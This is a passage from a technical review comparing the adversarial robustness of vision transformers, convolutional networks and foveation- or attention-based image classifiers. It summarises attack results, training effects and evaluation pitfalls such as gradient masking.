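*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern under PGD. With a perturbation limit of 0.3/255, ViT-B/16 misclassified 63.6% of the pictures and ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3%. At 1/255, the figures were 97.5% and 99.5%. The paper also tests a black-box attack that uses only the network's final label and searches for the smallest change that alters it. On 100 pictures, this attack needed a Euclidean change of about 4.0 for ViT-B/16 and 1.7 for ResNet-50. The attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot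 explain this difference. However, Benz and colleagues warn that causes other than architecture are nearly impossible to rule out when comparing publicly available networks.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also concluded that transformers are more robust, but their detailed results are mixed. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images that every network had classified correctly, with budgets including 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. ViT-S/16 did best under both PGD and AutoAttack. Under PGD at 1/255, however, the ResNets did about as well as the much larger ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16. Under the one-step attack FGSM, a ResNet also beat ViT-S/16.

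Even the results of Shao and colleagues give little reason to credit self-attention itself, as five of their networks show:

| Network | How it combines image regions | Accuracy under AutoAttack, budget 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | Self-attention over the whole image | 59.8% |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on a larger dataset | Self-attention over the whole image | 39.8% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Fixed learned weights, no attention | 34.5% |
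| ResNet-18 | Convolution | 14.3% |
| Swin-S | Self-attention within local windows | 7.9% |

MLP-Mixer came close to ViT-B/16 without self-attention, and Swin-S did worse than a small ResNet despite having self-attention in every block. The two versions of ViT-B/16 have the same architecture, but differences in training put them 20 percentage points apart. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

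### The high-frequency explanation

An image can be described as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry edges, texture and grain. Shao and colleagues proposed that transformers resist attacks because they rely less on high frequencies. To test this, they computed a PGD perturbation, removed some of its frequencies and added the rest to the picture. With a budget of 0.01, the high-frequency part alone reduced ResNet50-32x4d to 3.3% accuracy and ViT-B/16 to 33.4%. The low-frequency part alone reduced ResNet50-32x4d to 59.0% and ViT-B/16 to 55.8%, so the transformer was more robust only to the high-frequency part.

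Putting convolutional layers in front of a transformer made it less robust, as this explanation predicts. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% accuracy, while a version that received its input from a ResNet kept 27.7%, although that version was more accurate on unaltered images.

Benz and colleagues also found that transformers rely more on low frequencies, and added a second possible cause. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so an attacker can repeat a misleading pattern across the whole picture. They trained three small networks to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one, using one picture of each. The smallest successful perturbation that a standard attack found had a Euclidean size of 12.6 for the convolutional network, 27.8 for the transformer and 25.1 for a plain fully connected network. The perturbation for the convolutional network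 covered the image in stripes. The fully connected network has no attention but did nearly as well as the transformer, so this toy example suggests that the convolutional network's weakness comes from its repeated filters rather than its lack of attention.

The frequency evidence is inconsistent, however. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that perturbations against a ResNet were concentrated at low frequencies, while those against transformers spread over the whole spectrum. They argued that a transformer is harder to attack because the attacker has to alter more frequencies. The ResNet result is hard to reconcile with the idea that convolutional networks fail mainly because of fine detail.

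Shao and colleagues filtered perturbations that PGD had optimised over all frequencies, so their experiment also leaves out attacks designed to use low frequencies. Such attacks could do much better than the low-frequency part of an ordinary attack.

### What changed when training was more equal

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) identified two problems with the early comparisons. Researchers had often compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, which has about 86 million. They had also trained the networks on different data, for different numbers of epochs (passes through the data) and with different augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures). Any of these differences could affect robustness.

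Bai and colleagues therefore compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained each for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone. ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy on unaltered images and DeiT-S reached 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50, a far smaller gap than in the earlier study. At 4/255, both networks fell to 0%. Shao and colleagues had measured 43.1% at the 0.001 budget for a public version of DeiT-S trained partly to imitate a convolutional network.

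Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially with a perturbation budget of 4/255. At first, DeiT-S kept only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack, because strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the training images too hard. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. That put DeiT-S ahead of ResNet-50, until Bai and colleagues replaced the ResNet's ReLU activation function with GELU, which transformers normally use. ReLU sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. GELU has a similar shape but is smooth, and earlier work had found that it suits adversarial training better.

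| After adversarial training | ResNet-50 with ReLU | ResNet-50 with GELU | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 66.8% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 32.3% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AutoAttack | 26.4% | 35.5% | 35.5% |

The reverse swap had a similar effect. With the usual ResNet optimiser and no strong augmentation, DeiT-S's accuracy under 100-step PGD was only 31.9%, about the same as that of the ResNet with ReLU. Both networks' accuracy thus ranged from roughly 32% to 40%, depending on details unrelated to attention.

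The training setups still differed. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with its augmentation, so each network kept its own optimiser and augmentation. The tie at 35.5% therefore shows that a convolutional network can match a transformer of similar size when each has a training recipe that suits it, but it does not isolate the effect of attention.

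Shao and colleagues defended their use of public networks on similar grounds, arguing that training every network with the same recipe may favour one architecture. This is a fair objection, and their method does identify which downloadable network is hardest to fool, but it cannot explain why, because each network's designers had tuned it separately.

Transformers kept an advantage on shifted data, meaning pictures that differ from the training set but were not optimised to fool the network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%, or 6.3% with the best training recipe Bai and colleagues found for it. On pictures with altered textures, DeiT-S scored 13.0%, the ordinary ResNet-50 8.3% and the improved one 10.8%. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions, their error scores were 48.0, 57.9 and 52.3 respectively.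 After 300 epochs, DeiT-S was still ahead of ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters and similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, but its lead on ImageNet-A was only 19.2% to 17.6%.

Bai and colleagues attribute this advantage to the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures". Their experiments on shifted data varied the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation, but not the activation function, which had determined the outcome of the adversarial comparison. The result is good evidence that the transformer as a whole provides the advantage, but weaker evidence that self-attention does. It also shows that two networks equally vulnerable to adversarial attack can differ in their robustness to fog or blur.

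### Weak transfer between the two families

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured how often attacks transfer between transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are large convolutional networks with extensive pre-training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of about 16/255, attacks built on a Big Transfer model fooled the transformer ViT-L/16 only 11.8% of the time, while attacks built on ViT-L/16 fooled the Big Transfer model 34.3% of the time.

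When Mahmood and colleagues attacked each network directly, the strongest attacks reduced every transformer and every convolutional network to 0% accuracy, so weak transfer does not mean that transformers are robust. Weak transfer also occurs between networks without attention. Transfer was generally low between Big Transfer models and ResNets, which are both convolutional, and on ImageNet it was low even between two Big Transfer models of different sizes.

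Because perturbations transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks, combining the two can help. A transformer paired with a Big Transfer model resisted black-box attacks much better than either network alone, since a perturbation seldom fooled both. But the pair failed against a white-box attack that combined the gradients of both networks and used the transformer's attention weights. The pair therefore helps only if the attacker lacks access to one of the networks.

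### How the choice of attack can reverse a ranking

The measurements by Mahmood and colleagues also show that a weak attack can make a model look far more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional Big Transfer model kept 85.2% accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, and ViT-L/16 kept 56.3%. Under PGD, which takes many steps, their accuracies were 0.0% and 1.2%.

Shao and colleagues found that the transformer Swin-S was more robust than the convolutional network ResNet-18 under PGD, but less robust under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. With a perturbation budget of 0.001, Swin-S kept 40.0% accuracy under PGD and ResNet-18 kept 24.9%. Under AutoAttack, Swin-S kept 7.9% and ResNet-18 kept 14.3%.

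Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, asked whether ordinary attacks are biased against convolutional networks because these attacks tend to add high-frequency noise. An image can be broken into waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Their attack could change pixels, magnitudes or phases. It balanced increasing the model's error against keeping the Euclidean distance from the original image small, instead of capping the change to each pixel.

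Changing pixels was the most effective attack on the ResNets, while changing phases was the most effective on ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. The transformers were generally more vulnerable than the ResNets to changes in phase and magnitude, and the perturbations against transformers were concentrated at low frequencies. When Kim, Kim and Lee combined the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another, ViT-B predicted the first image's label 33.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50.

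The ranking also depended on the strength of the attack. Transformers were no longer more vulnerable to phase changes when the attacked picture was very close to the original, below a typical change of roughly 0.8/255 to 1.4/255 per pixel value. The large gap found in 2021 came from tests with a budget of 0.001, well below this level, so those tests covered only the range most favourable to transformers.

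An attack that changes pixels freely can turn any picture into any other, so it could have produced every picture that the phase attack produced, at the same distance from the original. If the phase attack fools a transformer with a smaller change than the pixel attack needed, the pixel search missed a better solution. Shao and colleagues checked that insufficient optimisation did not explain their results, but pixel searches may still have made some transformers look more robust than they are.

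The idea that transformers use more robust features has persisted. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) ranks networks by their reliance on different frequencies and places a group of transformers above most convolutional networks. The ranking treats low-frequency signals as robust and high-frequency signals as fragile, so it is a poor guide to robustness when an attacker targets low frequencies. For adversarially trained networks, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) recommends paying more attention to the low- and mid-frequency parts of adversarial examples.

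### Current results after adversarial training

Researchers now compare robust classifiers mainly through *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack and accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders. In April 2026, convolutional networks led its CIFAR-10 table with 73.71% robust accuracy and its CIFAR-100 table with 42.66%, both at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, transformers do better. The December 2025 version of *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists a highest AutoAttack score of 59.68%, for the transformer Swin-L trained with the paper's own method. Swin-L trained with an earlier method scores 59.56%, a difference of six pictures in the 5,000-picture test set. Convolutional networks are also near the top. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network that borrows many design features from transformers, was among the 24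 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

These scores come from different training methods, and the effect of training is large. Two transformers with about 87 million parameters each illustrate this. Their AutoAttack scores on ImageNet, as Xu and colleagues list them, are:

| Adversarial training | ViT-B | Swin-B |
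|---|---|---|
| ARD+PRM, 10 epochs | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| EasyRobust, 120 epochs | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Three-step PGD, 300 epochs | 49.7% | 56.2% |
| MIMIR pre-training, then 300 epochs (ViT-B) or 150 epochs (Swin-B) | 54.3% | 55.9% |

Changing the training shifts each network's result by 17 to 20 percentage points, while changing the network within a row shifts it by 2 to 7. Swin-B does best throughout, but among the normally trained networks of 2021, the Swin model was far behind the plain ViTs. A network's robustness before adversarial training is therefore a poor guide to its robustness afterwards.

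Xu and colleagues measured how several changes in training affected the smaller ViT-S. With 100 epochs of one-step adversarial training, it scored 31.4%. Adding MIMIR pre-training, in which the network learns to reconstruct clean pictures from attacked pictures with most patches removed, raised the score to 37.2%. Using a stronger attack during the final training raised it to 42.9%, and extending that training to 300 epochs raised it to 46.1%. Together, these changes added almost 15 points without altering the architecture.

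Training methods that work well for one architecture often fail on another. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) found that ViT-B/16 did much worse than convolutional networks under every adversarial training method in its comparison, and attributed this to a conflict between the architecture and these methods. A lack of pre-training may explain part of such gaps. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues' ViT-S scored 26.2% under AutoAttack after standard adversarial training from scratch, and 53.2% when the same training followed MIMIR pre-training.

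The clearest evidence comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which compared ViTs with ConvNeXts. It also tested ViTs in which a short stack of convolutions replaced the single layer that turns patches into tokens. The tables in *MIMIR* list the paper's ViT-S at 44.0% without the stack and 48.1% with it, and its small ConvNeXt at 48.6%. The stack added about four points, leaving the ViT half a point behind the ConvNeXt. In 2021, by contrast, putting convolutions in front of a normally trained transformer had made it less robust.

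Which architecture performed best also depended on the type of attack. Singh and colleagues got their best results with a ConvNeXt under the per-pixel budget, and with a ViT against types of perturbation not used in training. Both models had a convolutional stem.

With MIMIR, going from ViT-S to ViT-B, which has about four times as many parameters, raised the AutoAttack score from 46.1% to 54.3%. But model size has to match the available compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) chose the size of a convolutional network and the amount of training data together. On CIFAR-10, the resulting 79-million-parameter network beat an earlier 267-million-parameter one by about one point with the same training compute.

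The same study reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic, and found that the quality of the synthetic images mattered. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that larger training sets also lowered a ViT's error rate, both with and without an attack. But ordinary pre-training data is a weak substitute for adversarial training. Across 36 networks under black-box attacks, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) associates ten times as much data with a 3.2% reduction in attack success, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4% reduction. Data quality, architecture and training objective mattered more than the amount of data.

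Some recent comparisons still favour convolution. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which studied how to adapt pre-trained networks to new tasks while keeping them robust, found convolutional networks best on every dataset it considered. Unequal training also remains common. The November 2026 study of human-aligned categorization discloses that its ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than its two transformers and its ConvNeXt. Using those four networks to compare attention with convolution would repeat the 2021 problem of unequal training. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) traces the early claims to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks.

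### What these comparisons can show about self-attention

Comparisons of whole networks show that self-attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness to faint perturbations. Convolutional networks lead in robustness on CIFAR-10, and normally trained transformers fall to 0% accuracy at standard perturbation budgets.

The comparisons cannot isolate the effect of self-attention because a ViT also differs from a ResNet in its input patches, normalisation, activation function and training. A better experiment would replace only the layers that combine information between regions, tune the training separately for each version, and add low-frequency attacks and attacks on the attention scores, which AutoAttack does not specifically target. Self-attention could still slightly improve or reduce robustness, but the half-point difference between the best-matched networks makes a large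 effect unlikely under the per-pixel budget. Adversarial patches are a separate case because they concentrate the change in a few tokens.

These experiments provide no evidence yet about control, because outcomes there depend on the direction and duration of errors, which robust accuracy does not measure.

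## Still-image experiments with glances and foveation

Transformers and convolutional networks usually process a whole picture in one pass, at uniform resolution. Since 2015, several research groups have built image classifiers that instead imitate parts of human vision by cropping a picture, blurring it or querying it several times. Most of these classifiers kept far more accuracy under attack than ordinary networks. However, few attackers took the crops, blur or queries into account, and some of the largest gains shrank when they did.

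### Crops that the attacker did not expect

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tried the simplest kind of glance. They cropped an attacked picture to the area around the object, resized the crop to the network's usual input size and classified it with an unmodified convolutional network. The attack searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct label out of the network's five best guesses. Cropping undid most of the damage on ImageNet:

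| Network | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, then cropped to the object | Attacked, then three salient crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% | 78.8% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 81.6% |

The object crops used hand-drawn boxes, which a deployed system would not have. The salient crops came from a model that predicts which parts of a picture stand out.

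Luo and colleagues explain the recovery with the linear argument for adversarial examples. Near an image x of an object the network recognises, the score for the correct label is roughly w·x, and a perturbation η adds w·η. A crop T turns this sum into w·T(x) + w·T(η). The first term stays high because the network has learned to recognise objects at many sizes and positions, while the second shrinks because the attacker fitted η to the pixels of the original framing.

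The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights but not the crop. When Luo and colleagues computed the perturbation for the cropped object, accuracy fell to between 2% and 3%. Shifting the crop slightly restored accuracy to between 77% and 83%, and they concluded that a system can always switch to a crop that the attacker did not use. This defence only works if the attacker optimises for a single crop. An attacker could optimise over many crops at once, as Brown and colleagues later optimised their sticker over many positions and sizes.

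The smallest successful perturbation is easy to undo because it only just crosses the decision boundary. An attacker who knew nothing about the crop could still succeed by making the same perturbation about five to eight times as large.

Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, tested two classifiers that select their own crops from a stored picture. GFNet first processes the whole picture, shrunk from 224 by 224 to 96 by 96 pixels. It then takes three full-resolution crops of the same size, selecting each location based on the earlier views. FALcon starts from a grid of points, expands a box around anything that looks like an object, and passes the most promising box to an ordinary ResNet-50.

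All the attacks were black-box transfer attacks. With a budget of 8/255, PGD perturbations made for a ResNet-34 left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 31.5% accuracy and GFNet with 57.8%. A stronger transfer method left the ResNet-50 with 3.5%, FALcon with 34.7% and GFNet with 49.0%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 50.2%. Mukherjee and colleagues describe FALcon and GFNet as two to three times as robust overall as an ordinary network.

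Most of GFNet's advantage seems to come from shrinking the picture rather than from choosing where to look. PGD perturbations made for the ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 0%. When Mukherjee and colleagues shrank the same attacked pictures to 96 by 96 pixels, the ResNet-50's accuracy recovered to 46.0%, although it had never trained on pictures that small and scored only 52.4% on unattacked ones. GFNet scored 51.9% against the same perturbations.

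The protection weakened when the attacker shrank the images before computing the perturbations. GFNet then kept 18.0% against perturbations made for a ResNet-50 and 34.4% against those made for a ResNet-34. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept only 13.2% against the ResNet-34 perturbations, but GFNet had also trained at the lower resolution. The attacker knew only the resolution GFNet used. A white-box attacker could also target the network that chooses the crops, but the study didn't test this.

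### Blurring everything except one point

Unlike a crop, human vision keeps the surroundings in view, though less clearly. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) imitates this with R-Blur, which adds random noise to an image, then blurs it and reduces its colour more strongly farther from a chosen fixation point. A ResNet is trained on these images, with fixation points chosen at random. At test time, a second network predicts five points where a person might look, and the ResNet averages its scores over the five resulting images.

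Unlike the tests of GFNet and FALcon, these included white-box attacks. The table gives ImageNet accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, averaged over attacks of several sizes:

| Network | Unaltered pictures | White-box APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| R-Warp, which samples pixels more densely near the fixation point | 67.7% | 2.2% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% |
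| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% |

R-Blur lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures about as much as adversarial training did, and gave well under half the robustness. It handled accidental corruption such as fog and sensor noise better, scoring 39.0% to adversarial training's 34.2% across five levels of severity. R-Warp also imitates a fovea, and its score of 2.2% suggests that uneven resolution alone helps little.

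Shah and Raj removed R-Blur's components one at a time on a ten-class dataset. The noise added during training, which is unrelated to glances or foveation, contributed most to robustness, followed by the distance-dependent blur and then the use of several fixation points. A uniform blur of similar strength helped only slightly, so varying the blur with distance matters.

Shah and Raj checked for gradient masking by freezing the noise at test time, running up to 100 attack steps, and trying averaged and approximated gradients. None of these lowered accuracy much. However, they computed the fixation points from the unattacked images and kept them fixed during the attack. The attacker therefore could not change where the model looked, and the fixation points came from a clean image that a real system under attack would never receive.

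Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of fixation point. When Shah and Raj tried 49 fixation points per picture and counted a picture as correct if any of them gave the right label, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures rose by about ten percentage points. An attacker who could steer the gaze towards bad fixation points would probably reduce accuracy by a comparable amount, on top of the perturbation's direct effect.

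Part of R-Blur's robustness is certified. The certification procedure classifies 100,000 noisy copies of a picture and derives a radius within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change the majority label. Shah and Raj used preset fixation points for this test, so the gaze could not be attacked. A version of R-Blur trained without noise achieved more than half the certified accuracy of the full version. On ImageNet, at a small Euclidean radius of about 1 and with more noise in certification than in training, R-Blur's certified accuracy was over ten points higher than that of a network trained with noise alone.

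### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and its re-evaluation

An idea borrowed from eye movements briefly seemed to match the best adversarial training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) copied each picture at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels. To mimic the eye's tiny involuntary movements, they added random noise to each copy, shifted it slightly at random, and slightly changed its contrast and colour. A ResNet-152 received all four copies at once, so it did not take glances in sequence or choose where to look.

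For the second part of the defence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the network's intermediate layers. They had found that when a perturbation makes the last layer classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still represent it as a dog. They trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the outputs with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score, then each class's highest score across the layers. It then uses the third-highest remaining score for each class, so a single fooled layer cannot decide the label.

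Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, a combination of three such networks kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best adversarially trained network at the time.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its inventors' public code and built up an attack in stages. They ran each stage on 100 test pictures:

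| Attack, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws, different step counts and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

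The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from leaving CrossMax out of the gradient computation, which shows that CrossMax had mostly been masking gradients. The random noise and shifts had a similar effect because they made the loss so jagged that a single gradient was a poor guide to the next step. The attack used only techniques that were already known when the defence came out.

Zhang and colleagues could not attack the larger combination behind the 72% figure because its inventors had not released it. Their first version also contained an error that allowed perturbations far larger than the budget. Fort found the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. An ordinary network would keep almost no accuracy. The defence still kept more than 10%, but that is a small fraction of the original result.

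Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also argued that a model is probably robust if perturbations against it look meaningful to people, for example by gradually giving a cat the features of a dog. Some perturbations in the re-evaluation looked meaningful in this way and still fooled the network, so such perturbations are weak evidence of robustness for other models too.

### Selecting tokens and adding attention modules

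The more recent *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) builds both foveation and fixation into a vision transformer. Added convolutions give every token a mixture of fine and coarse detail. In each block, a small layer then selects which tokens to process, and the rest pass through unchanged. The model processes an image in one pass, and Akkaya and colleagues note that it has no blurred periphery and cannot revisit an earlier location.

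They compared this Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT) with DeiT-S, a standard transformer of almost the same size, using the same training on 100 ImageNet classes. Averaged over twelve attacks and one test with random noise, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 33.3% when FDT aimed to process half the tokens. The individual attacks give a less favourable picture. In the table, all attacks have a budget of 8/255, and the percentages in the column headings are the target shares of tokens:

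| Attack | DeiT-S | FDT, 100% | FDT, 50% | FDT, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 84.5% | 81.9% | 75.4% |
| One step from a random start | 21.9% | 34.7% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Ten steps of APGD | 8.9% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 46.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 16.6% |

Under APGD, the version that processes every token is slightly less accurate than DeiT-S, but accuracy relative to DeiT-S rises as the selection becomes stricter. For the strictest version, however, accuracy is 30 points lower under the momentum attack than under APGD with the same budget, so APGD must have missed many successful perturbations. A single-step attack also lowers accuracy more than APGD does, which is one of the standard warning signs of gradient masking.

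The likely cause is that each token is either selected or not, so the gradient gives no information about how to change the selection. Akkaya and colleagues used a version of the selection that passes gradients for training, but they ran their attacks without it. All but one of their attacks also used only one to ten steps.

The number of attacks does not compensate for this, since most of the twelve are close variants of FGSM and PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had criticised an earlier defence for the same reason, and recommended more iterations and attacks that work on substantially different principles. The half-token version keeps about 3% under the strongest attack in the comparison, so it has almost no advantage over DeiT-S.

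Attention modules for convolutional networks have a similarly mixed record. Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models*, added one called CBAM to a ResNet-50. It computes one mask that weights the network's channels and another that weights locations. The networks had no adversarial training. With a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, FGSM left these accuracies:

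| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with CBAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.6% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 42.4% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.4% | 19.3% |

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that attention helps when there are many classes, but three datasets are too few to establish that. The gain on CIFAR-100 is also doubtful, because the one-step attack again did better than the iterative one. With a budget of 0.2, a single step of FGSM left the CBAM network with 1.4% accuracy, while twenty steps of PGD left it with 2.8%. When they used five steps of PGD to transfer perturbations from another network, VGG-16, both versions misclassified about 72% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. The masks brought no clear benefit on any of the three datasets.

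### Repeated queries in S3TA

The strongest evidence for glances comes from S3TA (soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention), a model that combines them with adversarial training. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) adapted the model from a reinforcement-learning agent.

A ResNet-152 first processes the picture once and produces a grid of 28 by 28 locations. Each location i has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both with added numbers that encode its position. A recurrent network, an LSTM, keeps a state h that summarises what the model has found so far. At each step t, a small network Q turns the previous state into four queries. For one query, leaving out some minor inputs, the computation is

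$$q_t = Q(h_{t-1}), \qquad a_t(i) = \frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{784} e^{q_t\cdot k_j}}, \qquad r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{784} a_t(i)\,v_i, \qquad h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t-1}, r_t)$$

The softmax produces an attention map $a_t$ over the 784 locations, and the weighted sum $r_t$ is the answer to the query. The LSTM uses the answers to update its state, and the next queries are computed from this state. After the last step, another small network predicts the label from the state.

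S3TA's queries come from the LSTM's state, rather than from regions of the image as in self-attention, so they can target information that would resolve the model's remaining uncertainty. The attacker still influences the keys and values and, through the attention outputs, every later query. S3TA has no fovea, since each query can draw on the whole image at full detail. Every operation is differentiable, and the attention involves no random choices.

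Zoran and colleagues trained all their networks adversarially with a budget of 16/255, using either 10 or 30 steps of PGD per training picture. They then ran 1,000 steps of PGD that aimed for one randomly chosen wrong label:

| Network | PGD steps in training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Attacks that reached their target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.7% | 29.5% | 55.8% |
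| S3TA, 2 attention steps | 10 | 72.3% | 34.0% | 50.4% |
| S3TA, 4 attention steps | 10 | 72.5% | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| S3TA, 16 attention steps | 10 | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.6% | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| DENOISE | 30 | 66.0% | 43.4% | 32.5% |
| S3TA, 16 attention steps | 30 | 64.6% | 46.1% | 24.9% |

DENOISE, the previous record holder, is a convolutional network with extra layers that filter noise from its features.

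The two-step model is barely sequential. It sends its first queries before it receives any information about the picture, so only the second set can depend on the picture. Its gain of 4.5 points over the ResNet-152 must therefore come mainly from the bottleneck, which forces all the evidence through a few weighted sums. Each sum applies one map to all the channels, whereas an ordinary ResNet averages every channel separately. However, S3TA also uses a 28 by 28 grid of locations where an ordinary ResNet ends with 7 by 7, and the results do not separate the effect of the finer grid from that of attention.

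Going from two steps to four adds another 4.0 points, which is good evidence that adaptive queries help. The next twelve steps add only 0.7 points and slightly raise the share of attacks that reach their target. Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which models with more attention steps withstand more attack steps, but most of the benefit comes from the first four attention steps. Under 10,000 steps of PGD, the sixteen-step model kept 37.0% accuracy on 2,200 pictures and the four-step model kept 35.4%.

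One attack on the sixteen-step model targeted the label "bloodhound". Some of the four attention maps stayed on the object, while others moved to background branches that the perturbation had made slightly dog-like. The attacker had optimised only for the label, so this distraction was a side effect. In another image, the perturbation produced a visible beaver's head on a wallet. Zoran and colleagues do not report how often attention moved, and they note that many perturbations against S3TA show no recognisable shape.

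### How much of S3TA's gain comes from attention

Attackers struggle to make a network output a target label chosen at random from a thousand, because that label usually has little in common with the picture. They succeed much more often when they accept any wrong label. Under 200 steps of this untargeted PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, S3TA's accuracy was 9.8%, DENOISE's was 7.5% and the ResNet-152's was 6.3%. At 4/255, S3TA's was 46.8% and the ResNet-152's was 39.7%. Accuracy was 47.0% for a network that lacked S3TA's attention but was trained to make its loss more nearly linear around each picture. The best current ImageNet networks keep almost 60% accuracy at that budget under the stronger AutoAttack.

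Zoran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that PGD is not necessarily the best attack on sequential models, and say they used many steps for lack of a better alternative. Their further tests partly address this concern. Using a hundred random starts lowered S3TA's accuracy by only about one point. An attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs did worse than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking.

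Changing the optimiser made a larger difference. After 250 steps, S3TA's accuracy was 46.7% with PGD but 36.8% with Adam, a standard training method that adapts its step sizes. The ResNet-152 fell from 37.6% to 26.4% and DENOISE from 44.2% to 33.0%. PGD had therefore made all three look about ten points too robust, but S3TA's lead over the ResNet-152 stayed almost the same.

S3TA's advantage is credible against general-purpose attacks, but none of these attacks targeted the attention maps directly. An adaptive attacker could optimize the perturbation to pull attention off the object in the first steps, so that later queries start from a misleading state.

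Adversarial training matters at least as much as attention. The ResNet-152 with 30-step training had no attention but still reached 36.2% accuracy at 16/255, while normally trained networks lose almost all their accuracy under much smaller perturbations. Attention added 9.2 points after 10-step training and 9.9 after 30-step training, so its benefit did not shrink with stronger training. It also didn't lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, whereas the stronger training lowered it by seven to eight points. But every S3TA model had adversarial training, so the results don't show whether attention would help without it.

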